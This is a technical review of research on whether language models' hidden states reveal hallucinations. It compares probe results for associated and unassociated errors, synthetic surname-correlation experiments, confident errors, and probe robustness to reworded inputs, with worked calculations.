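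*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, published in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026, says that hidden states "primarily" reflect recall. Its first version, from October 2025, claimed that they encode only patterns of recall, not truthfulness.

### Sorting the wrong answers

The test questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covered only a person's father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Cheang and colleagues excluded places because an answer can be correct at several levels of detail, such as a city or a country. The Obama example was therefore not part of the test.

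The study tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 12,293 prompts. It graded the answers by matching names and used another language model to judge unclear cases. For each wrong answer, it blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

Their measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution before blocking, Q the distribution afterwards, and M the average of the two, the divergence is:

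D(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

H(P) = −Σ p·log₂ p is the entropy of a distribution P, which is higher when P spreads its probability over more outcomes. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no outcomes in common.

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.8 and blocking lowers this to 0.2. If we treat all other answers as a single outcome, M is evenly split and has an entropy of 1, while P and Q each have an entropy of 0.72, so the divergence is 0.28. If blocking instead lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.2, the divergence is only 0.01.

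Cheang and colleagues set the cut-off at the average divergence for correct answers. They labelled wrong answers above it as associated and the rest as unassociated. If the cut-off were 0.15, the first answer in our example would be associated and the second unassociated.

| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
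| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Associated share of wrong answers | 16% | 14% |

### What the hidden states look like

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* compares the three groups at each step of recall. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Measurement | Correct | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the subject's hidden states, relative to correct answers | 1 | close to 1 | about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15 |
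| Information passing from subject to last token in the middle layers | large | large | smaller |
| Average cosine between last-token hidden states within the group, layer 25 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
| Entropy of the output | low | low | high |

The cosines start at about 0.9 for all three groups. The prompts share the same template, so their hidden states stay close together unless much information about the subject reaches the last token. That information pushes the hidden states apart because each subject is different.

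In these measurements, associated hallucinations resemble correct answers in several respects, but a probe may still be able to separate them. Because the cosines compare answers within each group, two groups can be equally spread out but in different places.

Cheang and colleagues compared the groups' positions using the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. For LLaMA, the coefficient was 0.40 between unassociated hallucinations and correct answers but only 0.002 between associated hallucinations and correct answers.

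Hidden states can contain a useful truth direction even when the silhouette coefficient is that close to 0. Suppose they have 4,096 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and right and wrong answers differ by an average of two standard deviations along one dimension. Two answers from the same group are then about 90.51 apart on average, and two from different groups about 90.53 apart. The silhouette coefficient is about 0.0002, but a probe that uses that dimension has an AUROC of 0.92. Training probes is therefore a better way to test for a truth direction than measuring overlap.

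### Can probes detect associated hallucinations?

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for each type of error, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, and tested them on 200 of each. They also tested two measures that do not use hidden states: the probability of the answer and the subject's popularity, measured by monthly views of its Wikipedia page. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B, averaged over five random splits.

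| Input | Associated vs correct | Unassociated vs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from last token to subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For Mistral, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.63 on associated hallucinations and 0.92 on unassociated ones. In LLaMA, scoring the agreement among five sampled answers to the same question gave a similar gap, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.84 respectively. A model that retrieves the same wrong association each time gives consistent answers, so consistency is weak evidence that they are correct.

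With a cut-off of 0.5, the last-token probe on LLaMA caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated hallucinations, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged about 32% of correct answers.

Still, an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is clearly above chance, so the hidden states contain something that distinguishes associated hallucinations from correct answers. This is hard to reconcile with the original claim that hidden states encode only recall, unless recall itself differs between the two groups.

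The labelling rule could create such a difference. Every associated hallucination depends on its subject more than the average correct answer does, but the correct answers were not split at the same cut-off. Suppose half of them lie above it and half below, and a probe detects only how strongly an answer depends on the subject:

- It can separate associated hallucinations perfectly from the correct answers below the cut-off.
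- Against the correct answers above the cut-off, it does no better than chance if the two groups are similarly distributed.

Its AUROC would be ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75, even though it uses no information about truth. The way the researchers selected the errors could therefore explain the observed 0.69. Comparing associated hallucinations only with correct answers above the cut-off would test this.

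Other features of the experiment could also make the probes perform worse than necessary. The last-token probe has twice as many weights as training examples. It reads only the last layer, at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written its answer. Orgad and colleagues found that probing the tokens of the exact answer instead often improved detection.

Much of the probe's success on unassociated hallucinations can be matched without the model. Page views alone reach an AUROC of 0.87, and the probe's 0.93 closes about 46% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. For associated hallucinations, page views don't help, and the probe closes 38% of the gap between chance and a perfect score. Measured this way, as Garg recommends, the probe adds a fairly similar amount for both types of error. But a model has also learned the most about popular subjects, so this comparison may discount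 some of what the probe detects about the model's knowledge.

### Training a model to refuse

A developer could use the same information for refusal tuning, which trains the model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained one version of LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. They then tested it on 200 new questions of each type.

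This version refused 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It refused about the same share (29.5%) of the questions the original model had answered correctly, so it did not distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers.

The version trained on associated hallucinations refused only 33% of new questions of that type and 23.5% of questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the wide spread of the hidden states, which gives the model no common pattern to learn. But they trained each version for only one pass over 2,000 examples and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so longer training might work better.

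### How the mix of errors changes a score

If a probe detects one type of error better than another, its overall score depends on how common each type is. AUROC compares a random correct answer with a random wrong one, which is an associated hallucination with probability w and an unassociated one with probability 1 − w. For any fixed probe, therefore:

AUROC = w × AUROC(associated) + (1 − w) × AUROC(unassociated)

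We can use LLaMA's scores of 0.69 and 0.93 to see how large the effect could be.

| Associated share of wrong answers | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 16%, as in the LLaMA data | 0.89 |
| 29%, as for the most popular subjects | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.74 |

This is only an illustration, because the two scores come from separately trained probes. A single probe would probably do worse. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of both types, the AUROC on unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

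The calculation shows how a probe's score can drop on a new dataset even when the probe detects each type of error as well as before. A dataset of questions about celebrities, or one like TruthfulQA that contains many popular misconceptions, may have more associated hallucinations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* recommends reporting the two types separately.

But changing the mix can only move the overall score between the scores for the two types, so with LLaMA's values it can't fall below 0.69. When transfer lowers a probe's AUROC to about 0.5, as Mrykhin and Malykh found on medical questions, a change in the mix can explain the drop only if the probe also fails on one of the types.

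### How common are associated hallucinations?

Cheang and colleagues divided LLaMA's questions into three groups by the popularity of their subjects.

| Subject popularity | Correct | Associated | Unassociated | Associated share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% | about 1% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% | about 29% |

They suggest that associated hallucinations may make up a substantial part of the errors users see, because people often ask about popular subjects. The table only partly supports this. Even in the group with the most popular subjects, most wrong answers were unassociated errors, which probes detect well. The overall error rate fell from 95% in the least popular group to 48% in the most popular, so popularity is still a good predictor of errors in general, although the researchers argue that their results contradict this. However, popularity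 can't separate associated hallucinations from correct answers.

The share of errors that are associated could differ in other settings. The experiments used short completions about people and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, neither trained to follow instructions. A larger model may encode facts about more obscure subjects and so make fewer unassociated errors. Associated errors could then make up a larger share of the total, even if the model makes fewer of both kinds.

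### What the labels measure

The labels depend on the effect of blocking attention from the subject, so we should expect the strong attention to the subject that associated hallucinations show in other measurements. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer as independent evidence an experiment in which corrupting the subject's hidden states changed associated hallucinations about as much as correct answers. But those hidden states can affect the last token only through attention. If blocking attention from the subject changes an answer, corrupting what that attention carries should usually change it too.

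The sizes of the subject's hidden states and the popularity figures are better evidence, because neither was used to assign the labels. Both suggest that the model learned more about the subjects of associated hallucinations than about those of unassociated ones.

An answer can also depend strongly on the subject's tokens without the model recalling a learned association with that person. If a man called Hiroshi Tanaka never appeared in a model's training data, the model can still infer from his name that his father probably has a Japanese name. Blocking attention from the subject would change this guess a lot, so the procedure might label it an associated hallucination. Such guesses are probably not the main source of the label, though. They should be common for obscure people, but only 1% of answers about the least popular subjects were associated hallucinations.

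Incomplete answer keys, which affected ParaRel, are another possible problem. Cheang and colleagues chose relations that should have a single answer, but people who remarry have more than one spouse. If the model recalls a spouse that the database leaves out, the answer would probably count as an associated hallucination. If 20% of the associated hallucinations were actually correct, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.74 would score 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.69. Nobody has measured how many of these answers the data contain.

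### Features for known and unknown entities

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that models represent whether they can recall facts about a subject. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, is inactive for most inputs.

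They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. They then looked for features active at the last token of an entity's name for only one of the two groups.

Some features generalized across all four types of entity. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another was active for the invented "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. The features that generalized best were in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

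These features also affect what a model does. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the direction for unknown entities to its hidden states, it refused to answer almost all of them. It also refused to answer about a well-known basketball player. When they instead added the direction for known entities, the model invented an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Without the change, it had refused to answer. The researchers used random features from the dictionary as a control. The changes were large, about twice the usual size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

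The features also influence the attention step of recall. Adding the direction for unknown entities reduced attention from the last token to the entity, even for known entities, while adding the direction for known entities increased that attention. These results fit the weak flow of information that Cheang and colleagues observed in unassociated hallucinations.

A feature for a known entity still does not indicate whether a particular answer is right. It is active at the name "Barack Obama" before the model has produced an answer, whether the question is about his birthplace or his workplace. Like the probe that detects only the topic, a probe that used only this feature could score well across many entities but would do no better than chance on questions about a single entity.

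In a separate analysis, Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that predict wrong answers when the model does not refuse. They examined the activations of an instruction-trained Gemma model with 2 billion parameters just before it answered. The best general feature had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about unavailable information, such as an injured man's undisclosed condition. That suggests it detects uncertainty, so it should predict wrong guesses about obscure subjects better than confident mistakes about famous ones. Ferrando and colleagues did not separate the two types of error.

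### When the right answer is in the hidden states too

A model can retrieve the right answer and still give a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested whether the first token of the correct answer was readable from a model's middle layers when the model was about to give a wrong answer. They gave 500 PopQA questions to each of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted the token as readable if it outscored a comparison set of up to eight answers to other questions about the same relation. In a substantial fraction of failures, it was readable by all three of their methods.

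Whether the model chooses the correct token depends on how its final score compares with that of its strongest competitor, and a common word can start with an advantage. Ruscio and Thompson took cases where the model had failed and raised the support for the correct token to the level typical of its successful answers. In most of the models, the correct token then ranked first in most of these cases. But most full answers were still wrong, because getting the first token right often wasn't enough to produce the rest.

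These results suggest that a hidden state records more than whether recall is happening, since it can also contain evidence for a specific answer the model does not give. But the comparison answers come from questions about other subjects. For Obama's birthplace, they would be other people's birthplaces, which might not include Chicago. The correct token could therefore rank above them because it is more strongly associated with the subject, which the first step of recall would produce anyway. To flag the wrong answer, a probe would need to detect that "Honolulu" fits the question better than "Chicago", not just that both are present.

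A model may also produce an unassociated hallucination when it has stored the correct fact. In the first version of their paper, Cheang and colleagues interpret the weak hidden states in these hallucinations as a sign that the model has not learned enough about the subject. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall it. In 10 of 13 models, the gap between popular and unpopular facts was substantially larger for recall than for storage. A model may therefore fail on an obscure subject because it cannot recall a fact it has stored.

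*HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations by a different criterion and focuses on answers that conflict with information stored in the model. A wrong birthplace could be an associated hallucination whether or not the model also has the correct one stored, because the test of dependence on the subject does not distinguish these cases.

### Recall or the model's own judgement?

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) proposes a rival account of what probes detect, in which the part of a probe that transfers between tasks follows the model's own judgement of its answer. The paper cites Cheang and colleagues' work but does not repeat their experiment.

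Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times, and Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. For each of these, Lu took one right and one wrong answer and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu counted only judgements where the model gave "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 0.7. Lu took the hidden states from the end of the answer, before the model saw the request to judge it.

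The conflict cases are right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it accepts. A truth probe should score the right answers higher, while a probe for the model's judgement should score the wrong ones higher.

Lu first computed a direction from the clear cases by subtracting the average hidden state of wrong, rejected answers from that of right, accepted ones. If correctness and judgement each contribute a component to the hidden state, this direction contains both. The longer component then determines how the direction ranks the conflict cases, as with Bürger and colleagues' two directions for negated sentences. From the middle layers onwards, the direction usually ranked accepted wrong answers above rejected right ones.

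The same happened between tasks, even without labels for the model's judgement. Lu took the average difference between right and wrong answers in one domain and tested it on conflict cases in the other. The ranking followed the model's judgement in all eight comparisons. Lu also estimated separate directions for judgement and correctness. For every model, the judgement direction scored above chance whichever domain it was transferred from, while the correctness direction scored below chance each time.

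These results partly agree with the recall account. A model that has retrieved a strong but wrong association will probably also accept it, so both accounts predict that a probe will miss the error. But recalling facts about a subject cannot easily explain why a direction learned from maths problems works on questions about actors. A subject's popularity also cannot explain the direction Lu computed, because each question contributed one right and one wrong answer. Something closer to confidence in a particular answer better explains the results on both tasks.

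Lu's selection limits this conclusion. It excludes questions that a model got always right or always wrong in eight attempts, as well as answers the model was unsure about. It may therefore leave out many of the consistent errors that Cheang and colleagues would call associated. To test the two accounts against each other, researchers would have to block attention from the subject and also ask the model to judge the same answers, and neither study did both.

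## What happens to probes as misleading associations in the training data grow stronger?

Cheang and colleagues studied models that were already trained, so they had to infer how strongly each answer depended on a learned association. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, wrote the training data themselves and set the strength of one association. A linear probe and four other detectors performed worse as that association grew stronger.

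### A world of invented people

Wang and colleagues generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. For example, Gracie Tessa Howell comes from Camden, New Jersey, studied biomedical engineering and works for UnitedHealth Group. The training data covered 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded texts about each. A model could learn about them only from these texts.

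The association links surnames to attributes, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Each surname is assigned a value, such as a city. A person receives their surname's value with probability ρ, and otherwise a value drawn at random from all possible values. The surname therefore carries no information about the attribute when ρ is 0 and determines it completely when ρ is 1. Unlike the shortcuts in a probe's own dataset, this association is in the language model's training data.

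The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on these texts. They also continued training a partly trained version of SmolLM2-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on a mixture of web pages and reworded profiles. They then trained both kinds of model to answer questions about the people.

The models learned the association. When Wang and colleagues asked about people absent from the training data, the models gave the value assigned to each person's surname more often as ρ increased.

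### How the detectors performed

The detection test used questions about birthplaces. For the GPT-2-type models, the factual answers came from questions about 2,000 people in the training data. To produce hallucinations, Wang and colleagues changed these people's middle names, which created people the model had never seen. For SmolLM2, they used 2,000 random new names instead.

Three of the detectors use the model's output probabilities. Two are versions of entropy, and the third is perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. The fourth detector uses the model's attention patterns. The fifth is a linear probe on the hidden states at the layer that worked best on the probe's training set.

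Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but the AUROC of every detector fell as ρ increased, and most performed poorly at ρ = 0.9. SmolLM2 showed the same decline, so the problem is not limited to models trained only on profiles. The detectors also caught fewer hallucinations as ρ increased when the cut-off was set to wrongly flag at most 5% of factual answers.

### Why lucky guesses do not explain the decline

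Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. The surname's assigned city is then a person's real birthplace with probability:

q = ρ + (1 − ρ)/100

With ρ = 0.9, this is 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.901, so a model that guesses from the surname is correct for 90.1% of unseen people, compared with only 1% when ρ = 0.

For an unseen person, the hidden state depends only on the question and the model's weights. Neither contains information about whether this person is an exception to the surname rule, so if the model always follows the rule, no probe can separate its correct guesses from its incorrect ones.

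But that is equally true at ρ = 0, so it cannot explain why detection gets worse as ρ increases. It also does not match the experiment's labels, which depended on who the question was about, not on whether the answer was right. The people with changed middle names have no birthplace in the data, so a guess about them can be neither right nor wrong, and Wang and colleagues count every such answer as a hallucination. The probe therefore had to separate people the model had seen from people it had not, and a perfect detector of familiarity would have an AUROC of 1 at any ρ.

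A better explanation is that the model doesn't need to memorize most people in the training data. At ρ = 0.9, the surname also gives the right birthplace for about 90.1% of them, so the model can use the same rule for them as for people not in the training data. It has to memorize only the other 9.9%. If it memorizes only those, its hidden states may contain no sign that it has seen most of the people in the training data before.

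We can work out the effect in the extreme case where the model recalls only the exceptions. A perfect detector of recall then ranks the exceptions above all unseen people, but it gives everyone else the same score. Its AUROC is:

(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

| ρ | Surname rule is right (q) | AUROC of a perfect recall detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 0.55 |

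Real models probably don't reach this extreme. The GPT-2-type models were trained on the 50 texts about each person four times, so they may have memorized many birthplaces they could have guessed. Still, the calculation uses the same labels as Wang and colleagues and predicts the observed pattern.

Labels based on correctness would have given a less informative test, because the score would fall as ρ rose even if the signal of familiarity stayed equally strong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about people it has seen, all correctly, and 1,000 about unseen people whose birthplaces follow the same rule. At ρ = 0.9, it guesses 901 of the unseen birthplaces correctly and 99 wrongly, for a total of 1,901 correct answers. Even a perfect detector of familiarity cannot tell the correct guesses from the wrong ones, so its AUROC would be 1,000/1,901 + ½ × 901/1,901 = 0.76, compared with 0.995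 at ρ = 0.

The actual labels avoid this problem, so the measured decline is evidence that the signal itself weakened. But that signal indicates whether a person appeared in the model's training data, and the experiment does not test whether hidden states separate true answers from false ones.

### Refusals and model size

Wang and colleagues also trained models to refuse questions about people they had not seen, by adding such questions to the fine-tuning data with "I don't know" as the answer. The unseen people's names followed the same distribution as those of the known people, so a model could not learn to refuse particular surnames. The test covered all six attributes of 5,000 known and 5,000 unseen people.

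As ρ increased, the models refused fewer questions about unseen people and correctly answered fewer about known ones. In the more detailed results for a medium-sized model, nearly all the lost accuracy came from refusals, and the model gave almost no wrong answers about known people. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the drop in correct answers as a failure to retrieve knowledge.

The models therefore answered some questions about people who were not in their training data and refused some about people who were. We would expect this if questions about the two groups produce similar hidden states. Similarly, Cheang and colleagues' model refused questions prone to associated hallucinations about as often as questions it could answer correctly.

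Teaching a model to refuse questions about one attribute of unseen people also did not make it noticeably more likely to refuse questions about the other attributes. This was true even at ρ = 0, so misleading associations are not the only obstacle to transfer.

Larger models did no better. Accuracy and refusals both declined at every size tested, from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The paper's abstract calls these hallucinations "immune to model scaling", but a tenfold range of small models is too narrow to support that claim. The setup also rules out one of the main ways scaling could help, which is that a larger model can be trained on more text covering more people. Here, the unseen people are absent from the training data at every model size.

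### Real questions about real entities

Nobody can set ρ for a model trained on ordinary text. To estimate the strength of associations in such models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA and counted how often the entities in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as the entities in the model's answer. They took the most common of ten answers to each question and computed the Jaccard similarity:

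J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

If the question's entities appear in 80 articles, the answer's entities appear in 40, and both appear together in 20, then J = 20/(80 + 40 − 20) = 0.2. Wang and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by J. They graded the answers against SimpleQA's reference answers, so a hallucination in this test is a wrong answer, not an answer about an unseen person.

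They could run all five detectors, including the linear probe, on two models with available weights.

| Model | Methods | Result as overlap increased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | linear probe and four other detectors | AUROC fell for every method |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | linear probe and four other detectors | AUROC fell for every method |
| GPT-5 | stated confidence, agreement among answers | no probe |
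| DeepSeek-V3 | stated confidence, agreement among answers | no probe |

In the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues could not train probes on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 because they used these models only through their online interfaces. They instead used each model's rating of its own confidence from 1 to 5, and the share of its ten answers that matched the most common one. Both measures increased with overlap.

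The decline on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 is consistent with Cheang and colleagues' results on associated hallucinations. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the synthetic experiment, because the groups of questions may differ in other ways, such as topic.

The overlap measure J also counts misleading and accurate associations in the same way, and right answers are often closely linked to their subjects. Confidence may therefore rise with overlap partly because more of the answers are right. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models become more confident even when they are wrong, but they report average confidence for each group without separating right answers from wrong ones.

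A high J also doesn't always mean that a model has seen two names together many times. Two obscure names that appear only in the same single article have a J of 1, the maximum, while two famous names that share 1,000 of the 10,000 articles mentioning either have a J of only 0.1. A group with high overlap could therefore contain many obscure pairs, and their obscurity would also make its answers hard to judge.

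### The mathematical argument

Wang and colleagues also prove that confidence fails as a detector in a simplified setting. Each input x is a point on a sphere with a label y of +1 or −1. About a fraction ρ of the inputs lie in a correlation region. Labels there are +1 with probability 0.99 in one half and −1 with probability 0.99 in the other, so the average labels are 0.98 and −0.98. The remaining inputs lie in a noisy region, where each label is a coin flip with an average of 0. A model can learn those labels only by memorizing them.

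The model is kernel regression, which predicts labels from the labels of similar training inputs. A function called a kernel defines similarity. Given N training examples, the method chooses the function f that minimizes:

(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

The first term is the average squared error on the training data. The second penalizes functions that vary too sharply, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The detector uses |f(x)|, the absolute value of the output, as a confidence score and flags an input as a hallucination if the score falls below a cut-off τ. Ideally, it would accept every training input and flag unseen ones, at least where the model's only basis for an answer is the correlation.

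The table shows the confidence in three versions of the model when N is large.

| Version | Training inputs | New inputs, correlation region | New inputs, noisy region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, λ > 0 | near 0.98 or near 0, by region | near 0.98 | near 0 |
| Kernel narrow enough to memorize each input | clearly above 0 | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 0, fits all labels and still generalizes | 1 | near 0.98 | near 0 |

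With a fixed kernel and a penalty, the model learns the correlation and ignores the coin flips, even on its training inputs. If the kernel is very narrow, the model memorizes the training data, which makes detection trivial but leaves the model useless on new inputs.

The version with λ = 0 is closest to a language model, which memorizes many individual facts and still generalizes. For a typical new input in the correlation region, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average confidence over possible training sets is at least:

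0.98 − C/(δN^α)

Here C and α are positive constants. The subtracted term shrinks as N grows, so for any cut-off below 0.98 the detector eventually accepts new inputs in this region.

The proof assumes that similarity depends only on the difference between two inputs, that the kernel can represent the average label as a smooth function, and that the equations for fitting the training labels have a unique solution. It also requires either that the number of examples grows with the number of input dimensions at a suitable rate, or that the kernel has a sharp spike that lets it fit each training label with almost no effect on other predictions. Wang and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, including transformers, whose training behaves like kernel regression. The internal features of these networks barely change during training, so they are a poor model of how language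 models normally learn.

The theorem concerns the model's output, but a probe reads hidden states, which may contain information missing from the output. Even the output carries some information about which inputs the model has seen. With λ = 0, the model fits every training label exactly, so its confidence is 1 on training inputs, compared with about 0.98 on new inputs in the correlation region. With enough data, a cut-off of 0.99 would separate most new inputs from the training inputs, and the theorem does not cover cut-offs above 0.98. A gap this small would be hard to use in practice, but it means the proof does not show that the information is absent.

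The model's confidence is also appropriate. An average label of 0.98 corresponds to a 99% chance that the label is +1, which is the true frequency in that half of the region. When used to judge whether an answer is right, the detector is therefore wrong about 1% of the time in this region. Accepting these predictions is a failure only if the goal is to determine whether the model has memorized an answer.

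### Confident errors when the model has the right answer

In Wang and colleagues' synthetic world, a model is confident about unseen people because it relies on an association in place of a missing fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can also be confidently wrong when they have the correct knowledge. Ruscio and Thompson's results suggest that in such cases the hidden states may also contain evidence for the right answer.

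*HACK*, a later paper from the same group, classifies errors by whether the model has the necessary knowledge and whether it is certain of its answer. The answers about unseen people are uninformed guesses, meaning confident errors made without the necessary knowledge. "Certainty misalignment" is a confident error the model makes even though it has that knowledge.

The experiments used questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A model counted as knowing an answer if it consistently gave that answer when asked directly. The researchers then asked the same question in other, non-adversarial prompts with the same meaning and recorded when the model answered incorrectly. Certainty misalignment occurred in 9% to 43% of cases, in models with and without instruction training.

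To check whether the models had the knowledge, the researchers altered the hidden states to try to make answers more factual. This can help only if the model has stored the right answer. It reduced errors by up to 22% where the models had shown knowledge on the direct questions, but by less than 8% where they had not. The same intervention should not help a model give the birthplace of a person absent from its training data.

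The wrong answers on SimpleQA could be of either kind. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the models could answer the same questions correctly when they were worded differently, so their results do not show how many of the undetected errors were on questions whose answers the models knew.

*HACK* found that existing methods for reducing hallucinations, even those with good average results, did disproportionately badly on certainty misalignment, where a model confidently gives a wrong answer even though it can give the right one when asked directly. Probes trained to detect errors that models made despite knowing the answer did transfer between the prompt settings that produced those errors. But a method using probes trained specifically for the confident errors outperformed general-purpose methods by only 1% to 5%.

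## Do true and false statements stay separable when the wording is unfamiliar?

Wang and colleagues tested models on people who were absent from the training data. A familiar fact can also appear in wording that is new to the model, such as "Paris is in France" with typos, in an odd word order or in another language. If a probe detects whether the model treats a claim as true, these changes should have little effect on the probe's output as long as the model still understands the sentence.

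### Testing an old probe or training a new one

Researchers can test this in two ways. They can train a probe on the original wording and test it on the new wording without retraining it, as in most of the transfer experiments so far. They can also train a new probe on some of the reworded statements and test it on the rest.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. In the original wording, true statements are near (1, 0) and false ones near (−1, 0), so the probe learns the direction (1, 0). If the new wording moves true statements to (0, 1) and false ones to (0, −1), the old probe scores them all near 0 and has an AUROC of about 0.5. A new probe trained on the new wording learns the direction (0, 1) and separates them perfectly. If the new wording instead moves all the statements to the same place, neither probe can separate true from false.

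Only the second test, which uses the new probe, can show whether the information is still available in the hidden states. For example, an old probe can rank false negated sentences above true ones even though the information is still there. A neural network can also find patterns that a linear probe would miss.

Neither outcome of the second test is conclusive. A new probe can fail because it was trained on too few examples or on the wrong layer, and it can succeed by using a shortcut in the new data.

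Probes trained on the original wording have given very different results on reworded text. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty direction" in five models that had been fine-tuned on wrong answers. The AUROC was at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA questions in their original wording. It fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, on 106 held-out questions that were reworded by substituting individual words, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back.

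In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, a drop of about 7%. But this test was much easier, because the rewording only added a phrase such as "Simply put" before an unchanged answer. Neither experiment included a probe trained on the new wording, so the near-failure on paraphrased questions could mean that the information was encoded differently or that it was absent.

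### A new probe for each change

Haller and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained more than 2,000 probes to find out. They used ten Gemma, Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their four main datasets were Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, known as True-False, and question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. They changed the text in five ways:

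- **Typos.** They replaced, deleted or inserted one to five characters at random positions.
- **Punctuation.** They inserted stray symbols at regular intervals, from every 25 characters down to every 5.
- **Word order.** They rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, along the lines of "In France, Paris is."
- **Translation.** They used a machine translation model.
- **Negation.** They turned each statement into its negation.

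For each version of a dataset, they trained a linear probe and a neural network of Azaria and Mitchell's design on five-sixths of the items and tested them on the rest. They mixed the topics, which makes the test easier than Azaria and Mitchell's, which used a topic held out from training.

They also used P(True), which needs no probe. The prompt contains six examples, followed by a new statement for the model to label (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B.

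### Measuring unfamiliar wording

Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity. For a text of n tokens, this is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. A four-token sentence with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has a perplexity of 2.8, as if there were 2.8 equally likely tokens at each position. If a typo lowers the last probability to 0.001, the perplexity rises to 11.2.

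For each dataset, they then fitted a straight line to the AUROC of each version against its average perplexity. A negative slope means that true and false statements become harder to separate as the wording becomes less familiar. The slopes are standardized, so a slope of −0.5 means that AUROC falls by half a standard deviation when perplexity rises by one standard deviation.

Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False sentences. The table gives its slopes.

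| Method | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |

All three methods got worse on all four datasets as perplexity rose. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. The MMLU slopes are uncertain, with standard errors of 0.5 to 0.6 for this model.

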